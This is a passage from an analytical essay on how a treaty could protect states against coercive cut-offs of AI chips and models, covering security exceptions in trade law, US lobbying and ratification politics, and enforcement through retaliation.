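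A tribunal that reviewed only good faith would require less of governments, because it would not second-guess their assessment of the danger. It could catch a minister who announces a security measure and then offers to lift it in exchange for a lower tariff. But officials would learn to make such offers privately, and the Russian case suggests that a measure with mixed motives would pass, so this kind of review would mainly deter coercion by governments careless enough to reveal it.

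Another approach would let a state use the exception freely but make it pay compensation, or let the injured states withdraw benefits of similar value, which trade lawyers call rebalancing. The idea dates from the drafting of Article XXI. In 1947 the American delegate told the negotiators that a member could not be accused of a violation for using the security clause, but that other members hurt by its action could still seek "redress of some kind". Tribunals would not have to examine secret evidence about a model, but they would have to put a value on lost access, which is difficult. A rich state could also keep coercing others as long as it paid the compensation.

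The treaty would have to authorise rebalancing explicitly. China and others responded to the American steel tariffs with duties of their own. China defended its duties under the WTO's safeguard rules, which let countries temporarily protect struggling industries and allow a form of rebalancing. The 2022 panel held that those rules did not apply because the United States had acted under Article XXI. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* reports that the United States then won its own case against the Chinese duties.

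Time limits would force a government to reconsider a cut-off, which might expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with fresh reasons. But renewal can become a formality. US presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. A 30-day limit also would not have affected the June directive, which lasted 18 days. To deter repeated short cut-offs, the limit would have to cap the total days in a year.

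Prior notice and consultation would help customers most, because a hospital with two weeks' warning can move to another model. But notice also gives attackers two weeks to exploit the flaw that prompted the measure, and lets buyers stockpile chips. An exemption for urgent cases would solve that problem, but states could abuse it. The treaty could instead require notice within a few days after an urgent measure. It would need a penalty for failing to give notice, since members already ignore softer duties. GATT members decided in 1982 that they should tell one another about their security measures. In its case against Russia, Ukraine pointed out that Russia had reported none of its restrictions, but Russia still won the case.

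### Why an exception should cost something

Rosendorff and Milner, two political scientists, explained in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) how an escape clause can make an agreement last longer. When governments sign a trade agreement, they don't know how much pressure for protection they will face later. If the agreement allows no escape, a government under extreme pressure breaks it, its partners respond in kind, and cooperation may collapse. If escape carries no penalty, governments use it all the time and the agreement does little to constrain them. If there is a penalty, a government uses the clause only under severe pressure, and it accepts the penalty because it wants to stay in the agreement. This also shows its partners that the need was real. Governments are more willing to sign if they know they will have this option.

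An example with invented numbers shows how high the cost of using the exception should be. Suppose staying in a treaty is worth 36 to the dominant state, which could gain 5 from a cut-off in an ordinary dispute and 50 in a real emergency. Without an exception, it would break the treaty in an emergency, because 50 is more than 36. If using the exception costs 20, the state would use it in an emergency, for a net gain of 30, and keep the treaty. It would not use it in an ordinary dispute, because it would lose 15. Any cost between 5 and 36 has this effect. If the cost were below 5, the state would use the exception in every dispute, and if it were above 36, the state would rather leave the treaty in an emergency.

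If an ordinary act of coercion were worth 40 instead of 5, any charge high enough to deter it would also drive the state out of the treaty. Coercion could easily be worth that much in AI when partners depend heavily on one supplier. Also, Rosendorff and Milner were writing about protection for domestic industries, where governments can estimate what an escape is worth to them. Such estimates are much harder to make when officials fear a catastrophe.

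Still, the argument is right about a weakness in Article XXI. A state pays nothing if it qualifies for the exception, and faces a ruling that it has broken the law if it doesn't. The United States rejected the rulings on steel. A moderate charge might have let it keep the tariffs within the rules.

### Would a major power let outsiders judge?

A government that believed a model could help terrorists make a pathogen would not wait for a WTO panel to agree before acting. History supports this objection. The American treaties of friendship with Nicaragua and Iran had security clauses without the words "it considers", and the International Court of Justice reviewed American conduct under both. Newer American treaties include those words. Smaller states also want discretion. In the Russian case, Japan urged the panel to be deferential, and Singapore called the existence of an emergency "inherently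 subjective".

The objection is right about full review. A dominant state would probably not join a treaty that let a tribunal make the final decision on whether a model is dangerous. But the GATT rulings allow only limited review. The member still decides which measures are necessary, and Russia won its case. China, the other dominant state in AI, said in that case that the panel had the power to review Russia's use of the exception, though it urged "extreme caution".

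Most of the drafting alternatives do not require anyone to judge the danger either. A tribunal can tell whether a government gave notice, published reasons, let a measure expire or paid compensation without seeing secret evidence about a pathogen. The French case shows that a duty to give reasons can bind a state even when it decides for itself what its security requires. Anthropic made a comparable distinction in domestic policy when it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

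A government could still coerce another state under such a treaty if it gave plausible reasons, met its deadlines and paid. The treaty would therefore protect states less well than full review would, but Washington is not offering full review. The better comparison is with the USMCA's clause, which requires none of these things.

### Comparing the venues

No existing agreement clearly covers access to models and also has a security exception that is open to review. WTO law covers chips well and has an exception that panels will review, but it hardly covers access to models. The USMCA may cover access to models, but its exception is self-judging. The old friendship treaties may be the most useful for a country such as Japan, since their promise of freedom of commerce might cover models and their security clause is open to review.

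China belongs to the WTO and to the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), an Asian trade agreement that also includes Japan, South Korea and Australia. RCEP has a rule on cross-border data, but other members may not dispute a restriction that the government imposing it considers necessary for its essential security.

| | Chips | Access to models | Who can complain | Remedy | Security clause | Dominant states |
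|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO | Well covered | Hardly covered | Governments | Ruling, then authorised retaliation; an appeal can block both | Partly reviewable; the United States disagrees | Both |
| Regional agreements | Covered by rules like the GATT's | Possibly, through data rules | Governments | Panel ruling, then loss of trade benefits | Self-judging in the USMCA and CPTPP | United States in the USMCA; China in RCEP; neither in the CPTPP |
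| Bilateral deals | Particular shipments, or the partner's own promises | No enforceable right | Governments, in talks | Renegotiation or suspension | Seldom matters, because the dominant state promises little | United States with many partners; the two with each other |
| Investment treaties | Only as part of an investment in the state that imposes the measure | Only through such an investment | Foreign investors | Damages | Varies from none to fully self-judging | Both, but the United States with few major allies |
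| Friendship treaties | Possibly | Possibly | Governments | Court order, without means of enforcement | Reviewable | United States with some allies; not China |

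## Who would support such a treaty at home

A president of the dominant state might favour a new treaty on access to AI in order to keep foreign customers. But most lasting agreements also need votes in the legislature, and legislators hear mainly from organised groups.

### Why small groups organise better

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a policy's support depends heavily on how many people share its benefit. A successful lobbying campaign helps everyone who gains from the policy, including those who paid nothing, so each of them would like the others to pay. In a small group with large stakes, one member may gain enough to make paying for the whole campaign worthwhile. Few members of a large group contribute, because nobody notices whether any one of them does.

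Suppose a treaty on AI would be worth $10 billion a year. Five firms sharing that sum would get $2 billion each, while 130 million households sharing it would get about $77 each. Suppose also that an $8 million campaign would raise the treaty's chance of approval by one percentage point. That increase would be worth $20 million a year to each firm, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign. It would be worth $100 million a year to the households together, but only 77 cents to each. They could fund the campaign with about 6 cents apiece, but no single household's 6 cents would affect the result.

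Olson allowed that a large group can still organise if it offers members something outsiders can't get, as some farm associations do with cheap insurance. His theory fits less well when rich donors fund a cause or when voters suddenly start to care about an issue, and both happen in AI policy.

Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman modelled how a government weighs industry contributions against public welfare in *Protection for Sale* (1994). Each organised industry tells the government how much it will contribute under every possible policy. The government then chooses the policy that maximises C + aW, where C is total contributions, W is the welfare of the whole population and a is the weight the government gives to welfare. Because an industry offers more when it gains more, the government counts each dollar that an organised industry gains as 1 + a, and each dollar that anyone else gains as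 a.

Suppose a treaty gives organised firms $10 billion and costs everyone else $12 billion. It lowers total welfare, but a government that weights organised groups' gains and losses by 1 + a and everyone else's by a will sign if 10(1 + a) is greater than 12a, which is true whenever a is below 5. Opposing lobbies can also offset each other. If a second organised group bears $11 billion of the $12 billion cost, the government refuses whatever the value of a.

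Economists who later fitted the model to American trade barriers, among them Goldberg and Maggi (1999), found that the government gave welfare many times the weight of contributions. This offers only limited reassurance about a treaty against coercion, because welfare in the model covers only a country's own residents, and most of the people such a treaty would protect live abroad. VoxEU's *Globalisation for sale* notes another weakness in the version of the model for trade agreements, which simply assumes that some industries are organised and others are not.

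### Exporters and past trade agreements

Tariffs used to be the textbook case of Olson's problem. A tariff helps a few producers a great deal and costs each consumer a little. Irwin's *From Smoot-Hawley to Reciprocal Trade Agreements* describes how, until the 1930s, Congress set American duties itself and did not negotiate them with other countries. The Senate alone made 1,253 amendments to the House bill that became the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930.

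The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let the president cut duties by up to half, but only in return for cuts abroad. By 1939 the United States had made 22 agreements under it. Bailey, Goldstein and Weingast, in *The Institutional Roots of American Trade Policy*, argue that requiring reciprocity was the key innovation. A reciprocal cut opened a particular foreign market, which gave American exporters a reason to lobby for it, while a one-sided cut offered them only a vague benefit. As exports grew, more people wanted further agreements. They tested this argument on House votes in 1953 and 1962, and found more support for freer trade among members whose districts depended on exports. Michael Gilligan's 1997 study of twelve trade bills from before and after the 1934 act found that exporters had more influence on the later votes.

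Hiscox (1999), in *The Magic Bullet?*, doubts that the act deserves so much credit. Of 225 representatives who voted on both the 1930 tariff and the 1934 act, only nine had moved towards freer trade. Industries that competed with imports lobbied harder afterwards rather than fading away. In his view, the act survived because the Second World War wrecked foreign competitors, so Republican manufacturers temporarily stopped fearing imports. House Republicans opposed renewing the act by 87 to 3 in 1937 and supported renewing it by 84 to 63 in 1949. House Democrats moved the other way, supporting renewal by 286 to 11 in 1937 and opposing new negotiating powers by 124 to 115 in 1974.

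The two explanations are compatible. *Interests, Institutions, and Ideology in the Republican Conversion to Trade Liberalization, 1934-1945* finds that Republicans' ideology changed little but that they became more sensitive to exporters, a shift the act itself may have encouraged. Goldstein and Gulotty, in *America and Trade Liberalization*, add that presidents chose tariff cuts so that the losers never formed a majority in Congress. Reciprocity can therefore create a lobby for restraint, but the lobby may not last if the economy changes.

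The Uruguay Round of 1986–94, which created the WTO, worked in a similar way. About a dozen American companies, including Pfizer and IBM, formed a committee in 1986 to press for worldwide rules on patents and copyright, and they got most of what they wanted. McCalman (2001) estimated in *Reaping What You Sow* that the patent rules would transfer large sums between countries, with the United States the main beneficiary. Congress approved the whole package in 1994, by 288 to 146 in the House and 76 to 24 in the Senate. Along with large gains for exporters, it included a promise not to judge WTO disputes alone. That promise, the best precedent for a limit on American unilateralism, later restrained Washington's use of Section 301.

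*Lobbying for Globalization* (Blanga-Gubbay, Conconi and Parenti, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on lobbying. American law requires lobbyists to report their spending and the issues they work on. The three economists collected all 803 reports, from 112 firms, that named a bill to ratify one of 12 American trade agreements. They classified each firm's position using the report or the firm's public statements.

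Firms supported the agreement in 99.25 per cent of cases. Only two textile companies opposed one, the agreement with South Korea, and both supported those with Colombia and Panama. On average, a firm spent an estimated $253,000 or so a year on an agreement, but firms don't report their spending by issue. The firms that lobbied were larger than others and more likely to export, import or own foreign subsidiaries. Smaller exporters mostly left the lobbying costs to larger firms, as Olson would have predicted. Firms also spent more when the president's party did not control Congress, presumably because approval was less certain.

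The study measures how much firms lobbied, but not whether their lobbying worked. In 2016, 276 firms filed 1,041 reports that mentioned the Trans-Pacific Partnership, and 98.4 per cent of those with a clear position were in favour. Still, President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in January 2017, just after taking office. Labour unions, which mostly oppose trade agreements, spend far less on lobbying than manufacturers do, but they can mobilise voters.

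### Chipmakers, cloud companies and laboratories

In AI, large firms have been on both sides. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under an arms embargo. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* calls this a right of first refusal, because companies could still export chips that no American wanted. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS argued that chips were so scarce that every sale to China left another customer without them.

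Amazon and Microsoft, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the bill. Anthropic also supported it, while Meta and Google took no public position, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill*. AI safety advocates and politicians hostile to China also wanted it. Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the White House opposed it. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December. The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and leading lawmakers that week. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, later accused Nvidia of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. If his figure is right, the campaign cost little compared with the $2.4 billion Nvidia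 made from selling less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026.

A year later Nvidia was losing a similar fight. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). As introduced, the bill gave Congress 30 days to block certain chip licences. The committee's Republican chairman dismissed criticism of his bill as Nvidia's "lobbying talking points" (Newsmax, *GOP Rift*, 2026). In September Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to get the act's language removed from the new defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Congressional leaders nevertheless agreed in December to include it, along with two other chip bills. Eastland reports that it would keep Blackwell-class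 chips from China for at least 18 months.

By then, the Democrats had won the midterm elections, and Nvidia's compliance with export controls was in the news. The White House also did not fight as hard. It added provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, though it had not endorsed any of the three bills by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Trump had repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips. A small group with a lot at stake seems to do best when few voters are watching and the president is on its side.

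These fights were about China, but a treaty to protect allies would divide the same groups differently. The table lists their likely positions, inferred from their interests and from what they did in 2025 and 2026.

| Group | Main interest | Guaranteed sales to partners | General rule against coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Foreign sales | For | Mildly for |
| Cloud companies | Scarce chips for their own data centres | Divided | Mildly for |
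| AI labs | Foreign users, and chips for themselves | For models, wary about chips | For |
| Other domestic chip buyers | Priority in a shortage | Against | Indifferent |
| Security agencies | Freedom to act fast | Against | Against |
| Safety advocates | Power to stop dangerous models | Against, without a safety clause | Open to it, with a safety clause |
| Voters | Security and prices | Little attention | Little attention |

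An alliance between labs and chipmakers would be hard to form because they would not automatically back the same treaty. Anthropic, for example, supported limits on its chip suppliers' foreign sales but objected to government limits on its own. This position is consistent with its interests, and also with a belief that China should not have advanced chips.

Nvidia might not want a treaty much either. It obtained relief from export controls on its H20 and H200 chips by dealing directly with the administration. A company with such access can hope for its own exemption, while a treaty would also protect its competitors. Companies with less access have more reason to support a treaty.

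The agencies are divided, and the Commerce Department itself both promotes and restricts American AI exports. But an agency that can impose a licence requirement by letter in an afternoon would lose some of that freedom under any treaty that required it to give notice and reasons.

### The critics of the June directive

The June 2026 directive prompted a broad domestic coalition to oppose it within two days. AP's *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (2026) reports that more than 100 people, some from companies such as Adobe and Nvidia, signed an open letter from cybersecurity experts against the directive. The signatories wrote that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that removing them weakened America's defences. Security researchers already had groups that could act quickly, including AI Village, which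 has run public tests of AI models at the hacker conference DEF CON and helped draft the letter.

Critics of the directive had different reasons for opposing it. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* accepts that states may regulate their own companies and technologies, and objects mainly to the lack of openness. R Street, a free-market think tank, warned that the directive would encourage other countries to build their own AI and that any future administration could use the same power against a company it found inconvenient. Anthropic wanted a fair process written into law.

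These critics were in effect asking for better procedure at home. A treaty that required notice and written reasons would give them much of what they asked for, but they had less reason to care whether it also barred Washington from pressuring foreign governments. The coalition also lost its immediate purpose when the government lifted the restrictions.

Other AI companies had mixed interests. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that Amazon, which reported the flaw in Fable 5, is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale while Anthropic's best models were unavailable, so a company can gain when the government cuts off its rival's customers. But no company knows whether it will be next, and OpenAI soon limited the release of its most advanced model after the White House raised similar concerns. That uncertainty gives every lab some reason to prefer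 a general rule.

Speaking out also carries risks. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export control directive. Firms that depend on federal licences and contracts may prefer to negotiate quietly.

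At the G7 summit that month, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for an American-led coalition with binding safety rules, structured access to advanced models and chip controls that exclude adversaries, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Such a coalition would help the labs sell to allies, but it would not necessarily limit what the United States could do to those allies.

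### What American voters think

Polls show strong support for keeping advanced technology from China. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed 1,023 likely voters online on 18 June 2026, six days after the directive, with a margin of error of 3.9 points. It reports that 64 per cent would restrict advanced chip sales when national security requires it, while 25 per cent would rather maximise exports. The question's wording favours the first answer because it assumes that security "requires" the restriction. OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026) describes a May poll in which seven in ten respondents wanted to stop American companies selling sensitive high-tech products to China.

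Support looks weaker when a poll offers a neutral answer, apparently because many Americans have no firm view until they have to choose. In April 2025, Verasight asked 1,000 American adults whether they approved of "foreign policies that restrict China's access to critical technologies, such as AI". Verasight's *China tech-access restrictions leave many Americans undecided* reports that 40 per cent approved, 17 per cent disapproved and 44 per cent did neither.

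The question most relevant to allies concerned the Match Act, one of the three chip bills in the defence package. AIPI (2026) told voters that the act would make companies in allied nations follow American rules against selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Support was 63 per cent overall and 77 per cent among Republicans, with 14 per cent opposed. AIPI did not mention that allies might object or retaliate, but the result suggests that most voters do not object to imposing American controls on friendly countries.

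Voters also want more government control of AI at home. In May 2026, 77 per cent of 750 Republican voters supported a plan to let the government test advanced systems for security risks before release, according to ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which an advocacy group commissioned. The question named President Trump as the plan's source, which probably raised support. In April, a majority of voters said they would accept stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

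These questions do not measure how Americans would feel about cutting off Canada or Japan. A treaty's supporters would have some freedom to shape opinion on that, but its opponents would have a simpler message, because they could describe any promise to supply chips as a risk that chips will reach China.

### Partner states and China

In the countries that a treaty would protect, the benefit of secure access is spread across many organizations. Suppose a treaty is worth $1 billion a year to a partner country, spread over 100,000 hospitals, banks and other businesses. Each gains an average of $10,000 a year, which is hardly enough to justify lobbying for the treaty. Now suppose the treaty would cost a local AI developer $200 million a year in sales and subsidies because customers would no longer fear an American cut-off. The developer has a strong reason to lobby against the treaty, or at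 least for the government to spend its money and attention on something else.

European suppliers already benefit from distrust of American technology. In June 2026 France's domestic intelligence agency announced that it was replacing software from the American company Palantir with that of the French firm ChapsVision, and its German counterpart also changed supplier, according to the German Marshall Fund. Companies like ChapsVision and the French developer Mistral can present their products as protection against unilateral American measures. A treaty that removed the threat of such measures would weaken that selling point.

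Local developers would welcome a treaty that promised American chips, because most of them train their models on those chips. A French lab might resent a promise of American models, however. Partner governments could win over their own AI industries by negotiating for chips first, although American companies also want those chips.

In partner countries, the treaty's best-organised supporters may be companies outside the AI industry. The Match Act would direct American officials to negotiate with allies, then impose controls on the allies' makers of chipmaking machines if the talks fail. It would hit Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands, which expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Both firms have a large stake in a rule against this kind of pressure. The toolmaking industry has already won one change to the bill, which now allows servicing of restricted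 machines with American permission instead of forbidding it.

Other buyers most want predictability. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that shifting American policy has made it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. But it recommends that like-minded states spread their digital infrastructure among themselves, which would draw on the same budget as a treaty.

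China has similar interest groups, but they have less independent influence on the government. Foreign restrictions protect Chinese chipmakers from Nvidia, much as fear of a cut-off helps Mistral. Chinese rare-earth exporters lose sales when Beijing withholds licences. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties but does not defy the leadership, so persuading the leadership matters far more than winning a vote. This makes approval easier, but it also means few people in China could object if the leadership later broke the treaty.

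### Guaranteed sales or a general rule

Firms would lobby much harder for a treaty that promised partners specific supplies, and so guaranteed sales, than for one that only forbade coercion in general. The first kind could, for example, require Washington to approve licences for a fixed number of chips each year unless it showed a stated danger.

Suppose a cut-off would cost each of the five firms in the earlier example $4 billion, and a general rule would lower the yearly chance of a cut-off from 10 to 5 per cent. The rule would be worth $200 million a year to each firm. Raising the chance of approval by one percentage point would be worth $2 million to each, so no firm would pay for the $8 million campaign alone. Together the five would gain $10 million, enough to cover the campaign if they shared the cost, but each would be tempted to let the other four pay.

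Guaranteed sales have drawbacks for everyone else. Partners would get access through contracts that suit the sellers, and would probably have to accept a matching duty to buy, as in the American deal with the EU. Small countries that buy few chips would get little attention. In a shortage, the guarantee would send chips abroad while American companies waited, and supporters of the GAIN AI Act would campaign against it. A guarantee could also deepen the dependence that makes hold-up possible.

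Firms might also try to shape the treaty's text. A VoxEU column reports, as anecdotal evidence, that the drug company GlaxoSmithKline spent $2.12 million in early 2012 on lobbying that covered the Trans-Pacific Partnership's intellectual property rules, among other issues, and that the final agreement favoured drug makers. An AI developer with similar influence could ask for a clause against foreign laws that burden its models. The treaty would then restrict the freedom to regulate that a rule against coercion is meant to protect.

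A general rule would protect the choices of small and large countries on the same terms, even if their governments bought nothing. Its natural supporters in the United States are a few labs, some security researchers and free-market groups, and they would mostly be content if the government had to give notice of its measures and reasons for them. Foreign governments cannot vote in US elections, though they could hire lobbyists in Washington.

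The Uruguay Round suggests combining the two. Partners could offer something that American exporters value, such as equal treatment in public contracts, as long as the United States kept the general rule. Each exporter would then have a reason to defend the rule in later years, because it would lose a particular market if Washington broke its promise. Hiscox's history also suggests that some of those exporters might change sides if partners' own models became good enough to compete in the American market.

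### Three routes to American approval

The president can submit an agreement to the Senate as a treaty, ask Congress to approve it by statute, or conclude it alone, and each route requires a different coalition.

| Route | Votes needed | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | In practice, the president can withdraw |
| Act of Congress | A majority in each house, and usually 60 senators to end debate | The president may withdraw, but only Congress can repeal the statute |
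| Executive agreement | None | A later president can drop it |

Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, because it needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. NAFTA passed as ordinary legislation in 1993, by 234 to 200 in the House and 61 to 38 in the Senate, and would have failed as a treaty. The USMCA passed by 385 to 41 and 89 to 10, so it had enough Senate votes for a treaty. A treaty on AI would need support from both parties, and the 42 to 2 vote for the AI Overwatch Act shows that they agree on restricting China's access to advanced chips. Senators would probably insist that nothing in the treaty help China obtain those chips. That condition would almost certainly rule out a promise to China but could allow one limited to allies.

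An act of Congress needs a smaller majority but also requires approval from the House, where members worry more about local employers. All the agreements in the lobbying study went through "fast track", under which Congress votes yes or no and cannot amend the text, so legislators cannot remove the unpopular half of a bargain. The fast-track authority that covered the USMCA lapsed in July 2021. Without such authority, supporters could attach the agreement to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. But lobbyists can get a provision removed from that bill in the final negotiations, as happened with the GAIN AI Act.

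Congress could also approve agreements in advance. *The Institutional Foundation of U.S. Trade Policy* (Schnietz 2009) describes how it did this in 1934, when it delegated its power over tariffs to the president. A similar law could let the president promise secure supply to countries that made specified promises in return. Supporters would have to win one vote on the law instead of a vote on each agreement, and each new agreement could give more exporters a reason to support renewing the law. However, Congress would have to trust future presidents with this power.

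An executive agreement needs no coalition, and for that reason it offers partners the least. The president can promise how he will use the discretion that export law already gives him, for example by giving notice before a cut-off, but he cannot grant a licence that a statute forbids. If the AI Overwatch Act became law, it would therefore override any promise to license Blackwell chips to China. Washington suspended its technology deal with Britain after three months, which shows how easily such an arrangement can be abandoned.

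There is some evidence that an agreement's legal form affects how long it lasts. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko (2019) found that American agreements made as Senate treaties last longer than executive agreements. This may be partly because presidents choose the harder Senate route for promises they already mean to keep. Even so, a president who spends months collecting 67 votes gives partners some evidence of being serious.

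No route fully protects the treaty against a change of president. Presidents have withdrawn from Senate-approved treaties without asking the Senate, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and the courts have not stopped them. To prevent this for NATO, Congress passed a law in 2023 that forbids a president to leave the alliance without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested that law in court. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI treaty. It could also write the duties to give notice and reasons into the Export Control Reform Act, where they would bind the Commerce Department even after a president had left the treaty.

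## Enforcement by retaliation

Congress can write limits on export controls into law, but a later Congress can repeal them, so partner states would want their own way to penalize a breach. The usual way is retaliation, which means withdrawing trade or other benefits from a state that breaches the treaty. A treaty enforced this way lasts only while each member expects to lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking it.

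### When retaliation deters

Suppose a dominant state can gain G, once, by breaking the treaty, for example by using a cut-off to extract a concession. From the next year its partners retaliate, which costs it L every year. A loss next year matters less to it than a loss today, so it multiplies next year's loss by d, a number between 0 and 1, the loss after two years by d², and so on. The losses add up to L(d + d² + d³ + …), which equals L × d/(1 − d). The state complies if

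G ≤ L × d/(1 − d).

When d is 0.9, d/(1 − d) is 9, so one partner that can impose a loss of 0.2 a year deters only gains of up to 1.8. If the dominant state would gain 10 from a breach, it breaks its promise. Six such partners acting together impose a loss of 1.2 a year, which deters gains of up to 10.8, so the state complies.

The weight d reflects patience and the chance that the relationship will continue. A president who cares little about what happens after leaving office has a low d. The calculation assumes that retaliation starts within a year and never stops. The table shows the largest gain that retaliation deters under different assumptions.

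| | One partner | Five partners | Six partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.9 | 1.8 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| d = 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| d = 0.9, retaliation starts three years later | 1.3 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| d = 0.9, retaliation lasts only three years | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Only the six partners in the first row deter the dominant state from breaking the treaty for a gain of 10. Deterrence fails if one partner drops out, if the dominant state becomes less patient, or if the partners must litigate for three years before they may retaliate.

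### Maggi's case for punishing together

Maggi (1999), in *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation*, uses this condition to ask what the WTO adds to a set of bilateral deals, given that it cannot enforce anything itself. In his model, three countries set tariffs on one another's goods year after year, and the stronger country in any pair is the one that would lose less from a trade war. In an extreme case, each country buys only from one neighbour and sells only to the other. If a country puts an unfair tariff on its supplier, the supplier cannot retaliate because it buys nothing from that country, but the third country can because it is that country's customer. If the third country punishes the violation on the supplier's behalf, all three can keep their tariffs lower. An institution helps by checking whether a violation occurred and telling countries that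 would not otherwise have known.

Joint punishment helps in this model only where power is unequal. Between equals it adds nothing, because a country that expects everyone to punish it will cheat everyone at once, which doubles its gain along with its loss. For the same reason, the six partners' threat of 10.8 is enough only on the assumption that the dominant state can gain 10 from one of them and almost nothing from the rest. If it can gain 10 from each, it will cheat them all for a gain of 60 and accept the retaliation.

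A coalition on AI would therefore need members that are hard to exploit and able to hurt the United States in return, such as the Netherlands or South Korea, to protect members that depend heavily on American models. Six heavily dependent countries would be little safer for forming a coalition. A weak country could also pay a strong one not to exploit it, but Maggi shows that payments cannot fully replace joint punishment, because the weak country must also be willing to pay as agreed.

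Joint punishment creates a free-rider problem like the one Olson found in lobbying, since each partner would prefer the others to bear the cost. Maggi's basic model mostly avoids this problem because its countries are large enough to gain from their own tariffs, so they punish willingly. He then adds a small extra cost for third countries and concludes that they should punish as little as will work, and only when a strong country has wronged a weak one. With many countries, each one's share becomes tiny.

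Retaliation over AI would rarely make up for the retaliator's own losses in this way. If the Dutch government stopped exports of chipmaking machines, ASML would lose the sales. With exactly six partners, each at least knows that the threat fails without it, but the dominant state knows this too. If one partner stays out, the other five can threaten a loss of only 9 against a gain of 10, so the dominant state could give that partner almost 1 to stay out and still gain overall. A seventh partner would raise the threatened loss to 12.6, and the threat would still work if one partner defected, but then every partner could hope to be the one that defects.

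When Maggi wrote, no group of GATT or WTO members had ever openly imposed joint sanctions. He lists eight disputes from 1949 to 1995 in which a strong country gave way to a weaker one, including disputes over European quotas on Chilean apples and American limits on Costa Rican textiles. He suggests that the strong countries feared for their reputation with all the other members, but accepts that this is debatable. He chose cases in which the strong country complied, so they do not show how often strong countries comply.

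He also finds that a government's power to block an investigation need not weaken enforcement, as long as the other members learn of the blocking and punish it like any other violation. The United States has paralysed the WTO's Appellate Body by openly blocking appointments for years, and the other members have not punished it. In a smaller step, the EU's Enforcement Regulation has since 2021 allowed countermeasures when an appeal to the defunct body holds up a case, according to the Macedonian news site Denar, which relays a Politico report.

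### Steel, gambling and Cuba

The clearest success for retaliation was over steel. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel for three years, under the WTO's rules for protecting struggling industries. The EU and seven other members complained. During the case, the EU published a list of American goods, worth about $2.2 billion a year, on which it would raise duties if it won. The list included citrus fruit from Florida, a state that had decided the 2000 election. The Appellate Body ruled against the United States on 10 November 2003. On 4 December, days before the European duties were due, Bush ended the tariffs more than a year early.

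Several conditions favoured the EU. The rules for this type of tariff let it retaliate within days of the final ruling, without the usual arbitration over the amount. American manufacturers that bought steel were also lobbying against the tariffs, and Bush said the tariffs had done their job. The European threat probably affected at least the timing of their removal. The EU tried the same approach in 2018, when it responded to President Trump's steel and aluminium tariffs with duties on Kentucky bourbon and Harley-Davidson motorcycles. Cecilia Malmström, then the EU's trade commissioner, recalls in IEP Bocconi's *Trade and Economic Coercion* that duties on these goods sent a political signal in the United States at little cost to European consumers. But the American tariffs on European metal remained until the two sides replaced them with quotas at the start of 2022.

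Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people, had much less to threaten with. In 2003 it complained that American laws shut out its internet gambling companies, although the United States had opened its market for recreational services under the GATS. Antigua won the main point in 2005, but the United States did not change its laws. Antigua then asked for permission to retaliate by $3.443 billion a year, while the United States argued that the figure should be $500,000. In December 2007 the arbitrators set it at $21 million, mainly because they assumed the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races.

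Antigua could not easily retaliate with duties or restrictions on American services, because these would have raised prices for its own people and gone unnoticed in the United States. The arbitrators accepted this argument and let Antigua suspend its obligations on intellectual property instead, which would allow it to sell American films or software without paying the owners. WTO members authorised this in January 2013, ten years after the complaint. Antigua has not used the authorisation, and there is no public sign that the United States has paid it anything. When the United States withdrew gambling from its GATS commitments in 2007, it did compensate the EU, Japan and Canada by promising to keep other service markets open.

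A small country that loses access to AI might retaliate more effectively by suspending intellectual property rights, as Antigua was permitted to do. Copying American software would cost the country little and could worry American companies a great deal. But the arbitrators based the limit on the victim's own losses, and a small country's losses are small in dollar terms even when they are serious for the country. The companies might also withdraw more products.

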